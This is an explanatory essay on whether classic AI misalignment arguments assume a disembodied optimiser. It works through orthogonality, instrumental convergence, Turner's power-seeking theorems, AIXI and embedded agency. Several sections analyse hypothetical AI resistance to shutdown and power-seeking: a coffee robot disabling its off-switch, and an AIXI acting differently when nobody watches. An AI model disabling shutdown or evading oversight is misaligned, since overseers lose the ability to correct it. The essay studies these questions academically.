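# Do AI misalignment arguments assume an optimiser without a body?

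## Embodied, situated and embedded agents: what the dispute is about

The best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence may act against human interests describe an agent that has a goal and is very good at finding ways to reach it. Researchers who study how thinking depends on the body object that no real agent works like that. They think goals and intelligence grow out of having a body, living in a particular place and continuously interacting with it, so the classic arguments may describe something nobody could build.

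The standard example of a worrying agent comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Programmers give a superintelligent machine the goal of producing as many paperclips as possible. It invents ways to turn sand, water, air and finally human beings into paperclips, and people are too slow to follow its strategy or stop it. A thirsty animal, by contrast, has preferences that are part of how it stays alive, in a body that keeps losing water and has to replace it. It walks a long way to find a water hole, and on the way it tries a berry and spits it out because it tastes bitter. According to Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the bitter taste stands in for natural selection by making the animal reject the poison before the poison can kill it.

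The paperclip machine has nothing of the kind; somebody else gave it its goal. Heylighen argues that an AI system would stop if the electricity failed, because the data centre's staff and hardware maintain the flow of energy, which plays no role in the system's decisions. From this and related points, Heylighen concludes that people need not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate them. An animal and a planning machine plainly differ in where their goals come from, but it takes more argument to show that this difference makes the machine harmless.

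### The terms, tried on hard cases

An optimiser is a system whose behaviour reliably steers the world towards outcomes that rank high on some measure. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of something other than what its makers or users want. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), which separates rival uses of the word "alignment", gives a definition for catastrophic risks, under which a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". These definitions concern what a system pursues and brings about. They don't mention a body or a metabolism, so pointing out that AI lacks both does not settle the dispute. The objectors have to show that a system without them could not or would not produce the harmful effects.

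Embodiment means having a body whose form, senses and movements shape what the agent does and can learn. Situatedness means acting within a changing environment that the agent senses and affects as it goes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguished the two with a pair of examples in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991). An airline reservation system is situated but not embodied. It answers thousands of requests a second, and its answers vary as its database changes, but it deals with the world only through messages. An industrial spray-painting robot of that time was embodied but not situated. It had to correct for gravity, but it ran through a stored series of actions without perceiving the object in front of it.

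Sensorimotor coupling is the loop in which an agent's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves. For example, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) note in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that when the eyes move left, objects shift right in the visual field. On the view they describe, seeing consists in mastering such regularities. Embeddedness means that the agent is made of the same stuff as its environment and lies inside it, so the world can alter the agent itself, as a blow to the head can change how a person thinks.

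A chess program is an optimiser in one small domain. Its body hardly matters, since the same program can run on a laptop or a rack of servers. It is only slightly situated, because the position changes when the opponent moves, but the program receives a complete description of the board, which no real environment provides. Like every running program, it is also embedded, since it runs on a machine that somebody can unplug. A program can be embedded without its model of the world including that fact, as here, where the search covers chess moves but not being unplugged.

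A trading program is similar to the airline system. It reads prices and sends orders, and its orders shift the prices it reads next. Its actions therefore affect what it senses, though nothing physically moves. Experts disagree on whether to call such a program embodied. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether embodiment in AI requires a robot body or whether a software agent with tools qualifies. By the definition above, the trading program is situated but not embodied. It can still lose a lot of other people's money, which may partly explain why some people are impatient with the word "embodied".

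A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a feedback loop that runs through the air of the room. It steers the temperature towards a set point, so it is an optimiser, though a very weak one. Its shape contributes almost nothing, and it doesn't learn. Rafiee and Sutton contrast control systems like this, which register only how far the current state is from a target, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error and evaluates a course of action by what it led to over time. Reinforcement learning is much more sophisticated, but in both cases the standard of success still comes from outside the system, so neither feedback nor a physical presence is enough to give a system goals of its own.

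A program in a distant data centre can also steer a robot arm. If the arm only replays stored movements, it is like Brooks's spray-painting robot, which is not situated. If a camera sends pictures to the data centre and the commands depend on them, the arrangement becomes situated, and the arm's reach and grip shape what the program can do. It is less clear what the agent is, because the program makes the decisions but needs the arm to touch anything. Some roboticists also use a stricter sense of embodiment, which requires the whole creature to lie within its body, and the arm with its remote program would not meet that requirement. If the arm does count as the program's body, then a program can change bodies several times in an afternoon.

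A bacterium passes every test for being embodied, situated, coupled and embedded, and it also makes its own parts. When it senses that food is getting scarcer, it keeps changing direction until it is heading the right way. It has most of what the objectors say the paperclip machine lacks, but it has no plan. The chess program has almost none of these properties, yet it beats every human player. In simple cases, therefore, how strongly an agent optimises varies separately from how richly it is embodied. But the misalignment arguments depend on competence across the whole world, and the hard cases do not show that an agent can have this without a body.

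### From "bodies help" to "no life, no mind"

Embodied cognition is a research programme in psychology, philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and robotics, united mainly by opposition to the idea that thinking is computation in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Embodied Cognition* describes three themes: that an organism's body limits which concepts it can acquire, that other concepts should replace those of symbol and inference, and that the body is literally part of the cognitive system. A researcher can accept one of these without the others.

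The programme belongs to a family called "4E", for embodied, embedded, enacted and extended. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, trace the label to academic meetings in 2006 and 2007 and illustrate all four terms with a blind person navigating with a white cane. The skill is embodied because it depends on the arm as well as the brain; with a shorter arm, the person would have to relearn it. It is enacted because actively using the cane changes what the person can perceive and do. It is extended if the cane counts as part of the ability, and embedded to the extent that markings on streets and station floors support it. "Embedded" here means only that thinking depends causally on things outside the agent. The sense that matters for AI is stronger, since it means that the world can damage or rewrite the agent.

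The longest dispute in this field is over whether the body and surroundings are parts of intelligence or only causes of it. Newen and Gallagher explain the difference with a car: a motor is part of what makes something a car, whereas fuel only helps it run, and a car with an empty tank is still a car. Critics say that 4E theorists keep mistaking causes for parts. Some theorists reply that the distinction is not strict where brain, body and surroundings continuously affect one another. The dispute matters for AI because if a body is only one cause of intelligence, engineers may find another route to the same result. If it is a part of intelligence, a machine without a body has at best something else, and we would then have to ask whether that is dangerous.

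Cognitive systems research applies these ideas by studying and building whole agents that perceive, learn and act, often as robots. In this field, Brooks argued that an agent can act competently without a complete internal model of the world, which is in any case impossible to obtain. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, granted that creatures can control a startling amount of intelligent activity without reasoning or thought, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts.

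In *Are Robots Embodied?*, Ziemke distinguishes five answers to the further question of how closely a body must resemble a living one.

- On the loosest, a system is embodied if it and its environment can disturb each other. A granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra qualifies, since the wind disturbs the rock and the rock disturbs the wind.
- A historical notion asks that the system be the product of past dealings with its environment, which some software could satisfy.
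- A physical notion asks for a physical body and, in a stricter version, for sensors and motors.
- A fourth notion asks for a body with something of an organism's form. One wheeled robot carried two microphones set as far apart as a cricket's ears, and the spacing alone reduced the processing it needed to respond to particular sound frequencies.
- The strictest admits only living bodies, on the ground that cognition is what living things do as they produce and maintain themselves.

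Ziemke is most sympathetic to the last. He argues that robots have no needs of their own, so only a designer or an observer can say whether they have succeeded. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) also has a demanding definition of embodiment, but a different one. It counts anything with sensors, actuators and a policy for choosing actions as an agent, then ties embodiment to being in a world and being able to die, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. It also suggests that robust alignment might emerge only from something that lives under these conditions. So believing that bodies matter does not commit anyone to thinking that AI without them is safe.

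A defender of the misalignment arguments can accept the weak claim, that bodies help, without weakening those arguments. If the strong claim is true, and there is no mind without life, then machines do not have goals in the full sense. They could still steer the world as if they did.

### What the word means at one workshop

In April 2022 the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, held a workshop on these questions for computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and social scientists. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) report the talks and the arguments that followed in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*. They begin by conceding that every intelligent system, including artificial ones, has a physical body and a location in a minimal sense, which answers the crudest form of the objection. The open question is whether the body and location contribute anything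 substantial to intelligence.

The speakers gave the body quite different roles. For Nick Cheney, a computer scientist who evolves robots in virtual environments, embodiment concerns the body's physical properties and situatedness concerns its continuing interaction with the environment. A soft robotic hand, for example, moulds itself to an object that a rigid hand could hold only with careful control. Cheney also described the layout of a neural network as a body-like feature, though few philosophers would use the word that way. In the psychologist Linda Smith's work, the body matters because it determines which data a learner gets. Smith puts sensors on infants and records what they see. Very young babies see mostly faces, crawling babies see the floor, and toddlers see richer scenes that they select by exploring.

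The philosopher Lisa Miracchi went further, holding that many mental states have their meaning only through a continuing coupling with the things they are about. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that patients whom certain drugs temporarily paralyse almost completely stay conscious and think much as before. Another participant added that people with locked-in syndrome have written books by blinking. Miracchi answered that such exceptional cases do not show external factors to be inessential, but Millhouse and colleagues point out that her account seems to predict cognitive deficits in locked-in patients. The paralysis cases are strong evidence that thinking does not need a moving body at every moment, but much weaker evidence that it never needs one, since all these patients had previously moved about and handled things for years.

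The workshop came close to consensus on that last point. Even the participants most sceptical of radical claims agreed that body and situation play a large role in human development, but participants disagreed about what follows for machines. Some thought an AI system could learn a great deal from recordings of what infants see and hear. Smith thought this might work and still leave the system without an infant's general capacity to learn, and others doubted that learning from somebody else's experience could ever be as effective as learning from one's own. Participants also speculated that the language models of 2022 mixed truth and falsehood so freely because they had no stake in the world.

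### Four things "disembodied" can mean

"Disembodied" has so many meanings that calling the paperclip machine disembodied can express at least four different criticisms of the people who reason about it.

1. They model the agent as standing outside its world. Such a dualistic agent meets the world only through fixed channels for input and output, as the chess program meets the board, and nothing out there can reach in and change it.
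2. They treat its intelligence as independent of its situation. The machine plans equally well about sand, markets and people without a history of dealing with any of them. Heylighen's version of this charge is that the possible outcomes in an open environment multiply beyond what any computer could evaluate, so that an intelligence with no values to tell it what is relevant would be lost among them.
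3. They treat its goals as something handed to it, when real goals grow from an agent's own needs. The target here is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
4. They treat its power as independent of hands and supplies. A machine that turns the planet into paperclips needs mines, furnaces and electricity, and at the start people run all of these.

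Answering one of these objections may leave the others unanswered. Putting the planner into a robot with a gripper and a battery weakens the objection that it has no hands, but its goal is no more its own than before. If the planner has an accurate model of its own processor, it no longer models itself as outside the world, but it still depends on the people who run the power stations.

Heylighen's remark about the electricity supply can also support two of the charges. If it is about goals, it means that the system has no urge to stay switched on. That would no longer hold if the system protected its power supply as a means to some other goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same subgoals, such as survival and resources. The remark can also be read as a point about supplies, meaning that people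 can turn the system off. This would be true even if the system resisted, as long as people controlled the electricity and were willing to cut it.

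## The classic misalignment arguments and what each assumes

The prediction that a machine would defend its own electricity supply comes from instrumental convergence, one of four arguments that people often treat as one. The second is the orthogonality thesis. The third is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a powerful machine tends to wreck whatever its instructions leave out. The fourth comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved theorems in which most goals favour keeping options open. The four have different premises, so an objection about bodies can refute one without affecting the others.

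### Intelligence without good goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which agents are possible. In premises, it runs:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means.
2. An agent can put this skill to work for any final goal, that is, any goal it pursues for its own sake.
3. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

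The first premise is a deliberately narrow definition. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether Parfit was right, because the man could still plan superbly, and planning is what lets an agent change the world. Bostrom can even accept that some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, since a machine might plan superbly but be unable to fully understand those facts.

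In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell supports the second premise with the example of a self-driving car. The car accepts any address, and making it a better driver won't make it refuse addresses divisible by 17. But engineers designed the car to take its destination as a separate input. The embodied researchers doubt that general intelligence has such an input, and the example doesn't settle whether it does. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical agents such as AIXI and as physical ones.

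Bostrom also concedes some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be unintelligent won't stay intelligent for long. An agent may not count as having a goal until the goal is part of how it makes decisions. An enactivist could base much of an argument on this last exception.

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine can be very clever without being kind, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely a machine is to have bad goals. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things a mind could want.

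### Different goals, the same subgoals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess robot that will act to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take their resources, and in general behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

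Omohundro argues from economics that a machine able to improve itself would end up as an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a score, weights the scores by probability and picks the action with the highest total. His argument starts from the waste that inconsistent preferences cause. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, so a machine that can improve itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, but is sceptical that the pressure to avoid sure losses would produce one.

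Bostrom's version needs less economics:

1. An agent has a final goal that reaches into the future, and it chooses actions by their effect on that goal.
2. For a wide range of goals and situations, certain things raise the chance of success: continuing to exist, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources.
3. An intelligent agent recognises these means and pursues them.
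4. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same things, whatever their final goals.

Critics seldom mention that Bostrom's paper discusses bodies. Software agents can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so they may have little reason to protect any particular physical object. They only need something to survive that still pursues the goal. Bostrom also says that an agent's instrumental reasons depend on tradeoffs and circumstances. An agent may find that gathering resources is not worthwhile if it lacks technology that makes gathering them easy, or if its rivals are equally powerful. Even intelligence can stop being worth keeping. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

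A modest goal may not stop an agent from acquiring resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as no other action scores higher. Gallow's counterexample is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the delivery, whereas nothing in the paperclip agent's goal penalises taking more time.

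The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, yet few try to become one because it takes time and they might fail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad too, but other values rule out robbing a bank. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, while Bostrom's premises come closest to establishing the first.

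Individual items on Bostrom's list also have critics. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the whole argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

### The coffee robot, with numbers

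Russell's best-known illustration is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose it scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and succeeds nine times in ten as long as it stays on. There is a 0.2 chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it disables the switch first, delay and spilt coffee lower its expected score by 0.05, to 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. A robot that maximises its expected score therefore disables the switch. Russell insists that the machine avoids shutdown because it would otherwise fail at its objective, not because it fears death.

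The conclusion depends on the numbers. Disabling the switch pays only when the chance of shutdown, multiplied by 0.9, is greater than the cost.

| Chance of shutdown | Cost of disabling | Leave the switch | Disable it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.85 | Disable |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.65 | Leave |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.85 | Leave, barely |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.891 | 0.85 | Leave |
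| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Disable |

Anything the robot cares about can count against disabling the switch. If it gives weight to not tampering with its owner's equipment, that weight goes into the second column, which is Thorstad's point about the bank. The calculation also assumes that nobody else will bring the coffee. Suppose a person fetches it after a shutdown with probability *r*, and the robot cares only about the coffee arriving. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.72 + 0.2*r*. When *r* is above 0.65, this exceeds 0.85 and the robot has no reason to resist shutdown.

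The conclusion also fails if the robot doesn't know about the switch, which matters for the dispute about bodies. The chess program in the previous section has no unplugging in its model, so the chance of shutdown is in effect zero for that program, and disabling a switch could only waste effort. An agent that believed it stood outside the world would likewise have no reason to disable its off-switch.

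### Whatever the objective leaves out

Russell's argument starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it.

1. People give a machine a fixed objective that leaves out some of the things they value.
2. Some of those things compete with the objective, so that giving them up would raise the machine's score.
3. The machine is capable enough to find such changes and make them.
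4. So it pushes the omitted things as far as circumstances allow.

A small example shows why leaving a value out of an objective is much worse than weighting it slightly wrong. A household machine has 10 units of energy to divide between coffee and heating. If coffee gets *x* units, the coffee is worth √*x* and the warmth √(10 − *x*), and the machine maximises √*x* + *w*√(10 − *x*), where *w* is the weight given to warmth. The best choice is *x* = 10/(1 + *w*²). With *w* at 1, coffee and heating get 5 units each. If the designers set *w* at 0.9 by mistake, coffee gets about 5.5, and hardly anyone would notice. At 0.5, coffee gets 8. At 0, the objective omits warmth without penalising it, but coffee still gets all 10 units and the house freezes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) quotes a warning from Amodei and colleagues that such an agent might cause major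 disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

The example also fits Thorstad's complaint that some misalignment is harmless. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned by most definitions, but it isn't dangerous. Misalignment can be catastrophic only if the designers leave out something important or give it far too little weight.

Brooks thought no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set it, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well, but that they don't count in its objective.

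Thorstad has a better version of the worry. In one of Russell's scenarios, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which rejected it on the ground that the aim was to reduce suffering. This weakens the first premise, because a system that learned from human writing can fill in much of what an instruction leaves out, so designers no longer have to write down every value by hand. A sensible answer in a conversation shows that a model can recognise a bad plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what the same model would do after long training on a score that the bad plan improves.

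### Turner's theorems

Turner's thesis gives the instrumental convergence argument a mathematical form, using a Markov decision process. This model consists of the states the world can be in, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and an optimal policy yields the largest discounted total.

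In an example that Thorstad takes from Turner and colleagues, an agent's first move leads to a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. It can't come back from either room, but inside a room it still has choices, and the right-hand room offers more of them. The argument then runs:

1. The world is a finite Markov decision process, and the agent follows an optimal policy.
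2. Staying on gives the agent everything that shutdown offers, once we relabel the states, and more besides.
3. Every way of shuffling the same rewards among the states counts equally.
4. So under most reward functions, the agent avoids shutdown.

"Most" in the conclusion means most of these shufflings. Suppose the shutdown state has a reward of 3 and the best states in the rooms have 2 and 1, so the agent shuts itself down. If the 3 is swapped with the reward of a state in the right-hand room, the agent goes right instead. Now suppose a very patient agent can settle in five places, one of them shutdown, and each has a different reward. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards, and the highest falls on shutdown in 24 of them. In the other 96, or 80 per cent, the agent stays on. With shutdown and 99 other places to settle, it stays on in 99 per cent of the assignments.

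The general theorem is more careful. If one region contains a relabelled copy of another, and the agent can reach each only by its own first move, then at least as many shufflings favour entering the larger region as favour the smaller. This holds for any discount factor. A companion theorem does the same for power, which Turner and colleagues define as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

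Here *V\**(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. Power is therefore how well the agent could do from *s*, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

The model includes wear and injury only if the modeller adds states for them. By default, the agent's body never breaks, and thinking and staying on use no resources. A modeller could fix this fairly easily, for example by treating a broken arm as a state from which the agent can reach fewer other states. It is harder to include a world that changes the agent itself. The definition of *V\** assumes that the reward function and the optimal policy stay the same forever, so the model can't represent a virus, a retraining run or a blow to the head that changes what the agent wants. Turner's later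 results drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and cover a wide range of decision procedures. They also show that the tendency to seek power becomes more common as the power at stake grows.

Thorstad's sharpest criticism is of the way the argument counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, then by the same theorem the agent should tend to go there rather than enter either room. Either we could make these agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are much alike, in which case the number of states was always a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. Thorstad adds that training doesn't shuffle rewards among states at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road, but that doesn't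 mean someone who helps her could easily have wanted to rob her instead. The theorems are sound, but how they apply to real machines depends on whether training produces anything like a random shuffle, and the model doesn't include training. The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from everyone else is also a conjecture in the original work.

### Gallow's objection

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, has randomly drawn desires. He assumes that every possible world is equally likely to please Sia, and that learning how much Sia likes one world gives no information about how much it likes any other. In a one-off decision between any two actions, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the choice is between taking over the world and leaving it alone.

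Gallow does find three biases. If we also assume that the desires follow a bell curve, Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. Without that assumption, Sia still leans towards actions that allow more choices later and, in many simple cases, towards keeping its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Better thinking may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what a cleverer Sia would choose.

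Preferring to have later choices is also different from preferring to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette that leads to the same choice again if Sia survives. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull the trigger. An agent may also be biased towards a choice and still be unlikely to make it. People asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but any one person is unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

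In Tarsney's reply, Sia's counterpart has desires only about final outcomes. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever its death would have brought about by doing nothing, and it can normally bring about other outcomes too. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose survival. This is compatible with Gallow's result because Gallow lets Sia care about everything, including whether it is alive while it does nothing. Dying and surviving while doing nothing are then different prospects, and Sia might prefer either one. Which result applies to a real machine depends largely on whether the machine would care only about outcomes or also about how it reaches them.

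Gallow draws desires from a probability distribution in which an agent that would love a world with a thousand paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to love a world with a thousand and one. Real goals are surely more orderly. Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow identified this distribution as the assumption to challenge and asked critics which one they would use instead.

Tarsney also concedes limits to his defence of convergence. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will choose. An agent that is content with nearly everything wants protection from the few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones, and these are different kinds of power. The prediction that agents will seek power is strongest for a machine with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would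 be attractive under almost any goal. It is weak in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky. So even the strongest defence of convergence depends on how much a machine could do, which depends partly on its physical abilities and supplies.

### Which premises need a disembodied agent

The table shows whether each premise assumes that the agent is disembodied, in each of the four senses from the previous section. "Needed" means that the argument fails if the assumption is false. "Simplifies" means that a defender could restate the premise without the assumption, and a dash means that the premise doesn't use it. "Opposite" means that the premise requires the agent to be part of the world, or to know that it is, since nobody can switch off an agent outside the world. The premise in the last row isn't part of any of the four arguments, but each argument needs it to conclude that the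 result would be a catastrophe.

| Premise | Agent stands outside its world | Intelligence independent of situation | Goal handed to the agent | Power independent of hands and supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orthogonality:** intelligence is skill at planning | – | Simplifies | – | – |
| The skill can serve any goal | – | Needed | Needed | – |
| **Instrumental convergence:** a lasting goal guides the agent's actions | Simplifies | – | Simplifies (an animal's own goals would do) | – |
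| Survival and resources help with most goals | Opposite | – | – | – |
| The agent recognises these means and pursues them | Opposite | Needed | – | Simplifies |
| **Omitted values:** a fixed objective leaves things out | – | – | Needed | – |
| Some of these things compete with the objective | – | – | – | – |
| The machine can find and make the changes | – | Needed | – | Needed |
| **Turner's theorems:** a finite decision process and an optimal policy | Needed for the proof | Simplifies | – | – |
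| Staying on offers more than shutdown | – | – | – | Simplifies (running costs nothing) |
| All shufflings of the rewards count equally | – | – | Needed | – |
| **Further step:** the machine succeeds against human resistance | – | Needed | – | Needed |

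## Agents modelled as standing outside their world

The clearest case of an agent outside its world is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and acts to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody can build it, because no computer could finish the calculation. Theorists use it to work out how a nearly perfect agent would behave, and its formula defines exactly where they place the boundary between agent and world.

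### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step AIXI sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its rule for step *k* as

*aₖ* = arg max(*aₖ*) Σ(*oₖrₖ*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*oₘrₘ*) [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

Here *m* is the last step the rule takes into account, and *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The final sum covers every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*aₘ*) = *o*₁*r*₁…*oₘrₘ*. The rule is easiest to read from right to left.

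- Each program *q* is a guess about the entire environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints the observations and rewards that follow. A program of ℓ(*q*) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so every extra bit halves the weight, and a program that gets the past wrong drops out.
- The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until step *m*.
- Each Σ to the left of the bracket averages over what the environment might send back, and each "max" picks the best action at that step. The calculation works backwards from step *m* to the present.
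- "Arg max" returns the action that starts the best course.

Two features of AIXI place the agent outside its world. The programs that model the environment receive actions as input, so none of them contains the process that chooses those actions. The calculation also takes a "max" at every later step, which assumes that the agent will still be there and choosing as well as ever. Turner's theorems also separate the agent from its world, by holding its goal and policy fixed forever. Demski and Garrabrant add that AIXI is uncomputable while every environment it considers is computable, so the agent is computationally more powerful than its world.

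### The anvil

Suppose AIXI controls a robot, the computer running AIXI is in the robot's head, and there is an anvil nearby. Two programs fit everything the robot has seen, and both predict a total reward of 5 if the robot leaves the anvil alone. If the robot drops the anvil on its own head, the first program, which is 10 bits long, predicts a total reward of 4 because this wastes time, and the second, which is 12 bits long, predicts 10. AIXI gives the first program four times the weight of the second because it is 2 bits shorter. The expected reward for dropping the anvil is therefore 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, which is more than 5, so the robot drops it.

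The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and a computable version of it would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". *Anvil Problem* quotes his view that they can't conceive of an outside event changing their own computations. Some program in AIXI's collection does correctly predict zero reward forever after the blow. But AIXI has no special reason to favour that program, because it can't reason, as a person would, that the anvil would land on the thing doing the thinking.

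The arithmetic also depends on *U*. A different universal computer could make the second program the shorter one, or make both so long that they hardly count. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), without further assumptions about *U*, nobody can guarantee that AIXI succeeds even at every sequence prediction task. The paper also notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. This is a problem for actions that an agent should learn about without trying them, such as dropping an anvil on its own head.

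Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI can represent its own death. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, say 0.9, because some programs run forever without printing that observation. They interpreted the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, and proved that such an agent acts as if death were a permanent state with zero reward.

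Because death is worth 0, an agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 avoids certain death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, a life worth 0.6 becomes worth −0.4 while death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself at the first opportunity. Shifting all the rewards by the same amount normally changes nothing in reinforcement learning. AIXI also becomes surer of its survival the longer it lives, because it collects evidence only while alive. Its estimate of the danger on the path it follows tends to zero, however dangerous the path really is.

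AIXI can represent its experiences stopping, so Yudkowsky's claim is too strong about death. The claim does hold for injury, because AIXI can't represent damage that leaves it running but makes it choose badly.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob B argues with an invented defender who wants to repair AIXI without changing its formula. The defender first proposes a scanner that reports the state of AIXI's transistors. Rob B replies that AIXI would predict the scanner's reports very well but still expect its future actions to come from the same perfect calculation. The defender then suggests punishing AIXI a little more the closer it gets to danger. Rob B objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. It might also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, or notice that it is punished only when someone's hand is near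 the button, and jump when nobody is watching. A person who sees others die can draw conclusions about a class of creatures that includes the observer, but AIXI has no such class to put itself in.

### Alexei and Emmy

Like embodied cognition researchers, some AI risk researchers have objected to agents like this. Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries about AI risk more than most organisations do. They call agents like AIXI "dualistic" and regard dualism as an approximation "especially prone to breaking down as AI systems become smarter".

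"Embedded Agency", by Demski and Garrabrant, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and has no fixed screen or controller. She is smaller than her world, is made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it, and can reason about herself and improve herself. Demski and Garrabrant think they understand how Alexei works but not how Emmy does, and they divide her difficulties into four subproblems.

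Decision theory is the first of these, because Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world. Suppose an agent can take a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note and knows its own program. The program searches for a proof about what each choice would bring, takes the 5 if it finds a proof that the 5 brings more, and otherwise takes the 10. In logic, a false statement implies anything, so if the agent takes the 5, "if I take the 10, I get nothing" counts as true. By Löb's theorem, a statement is provable if one can prove that it would be true if it were provable. Given enough time, the program therefore finds a proof that the 10 is worthless and takes the 5, which makes its reasoning correct, so more thinking doesn't change the choice.

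Embedded world-models are difficult because Emmy can't fit an exact model of the world inside her head, and because the model is part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

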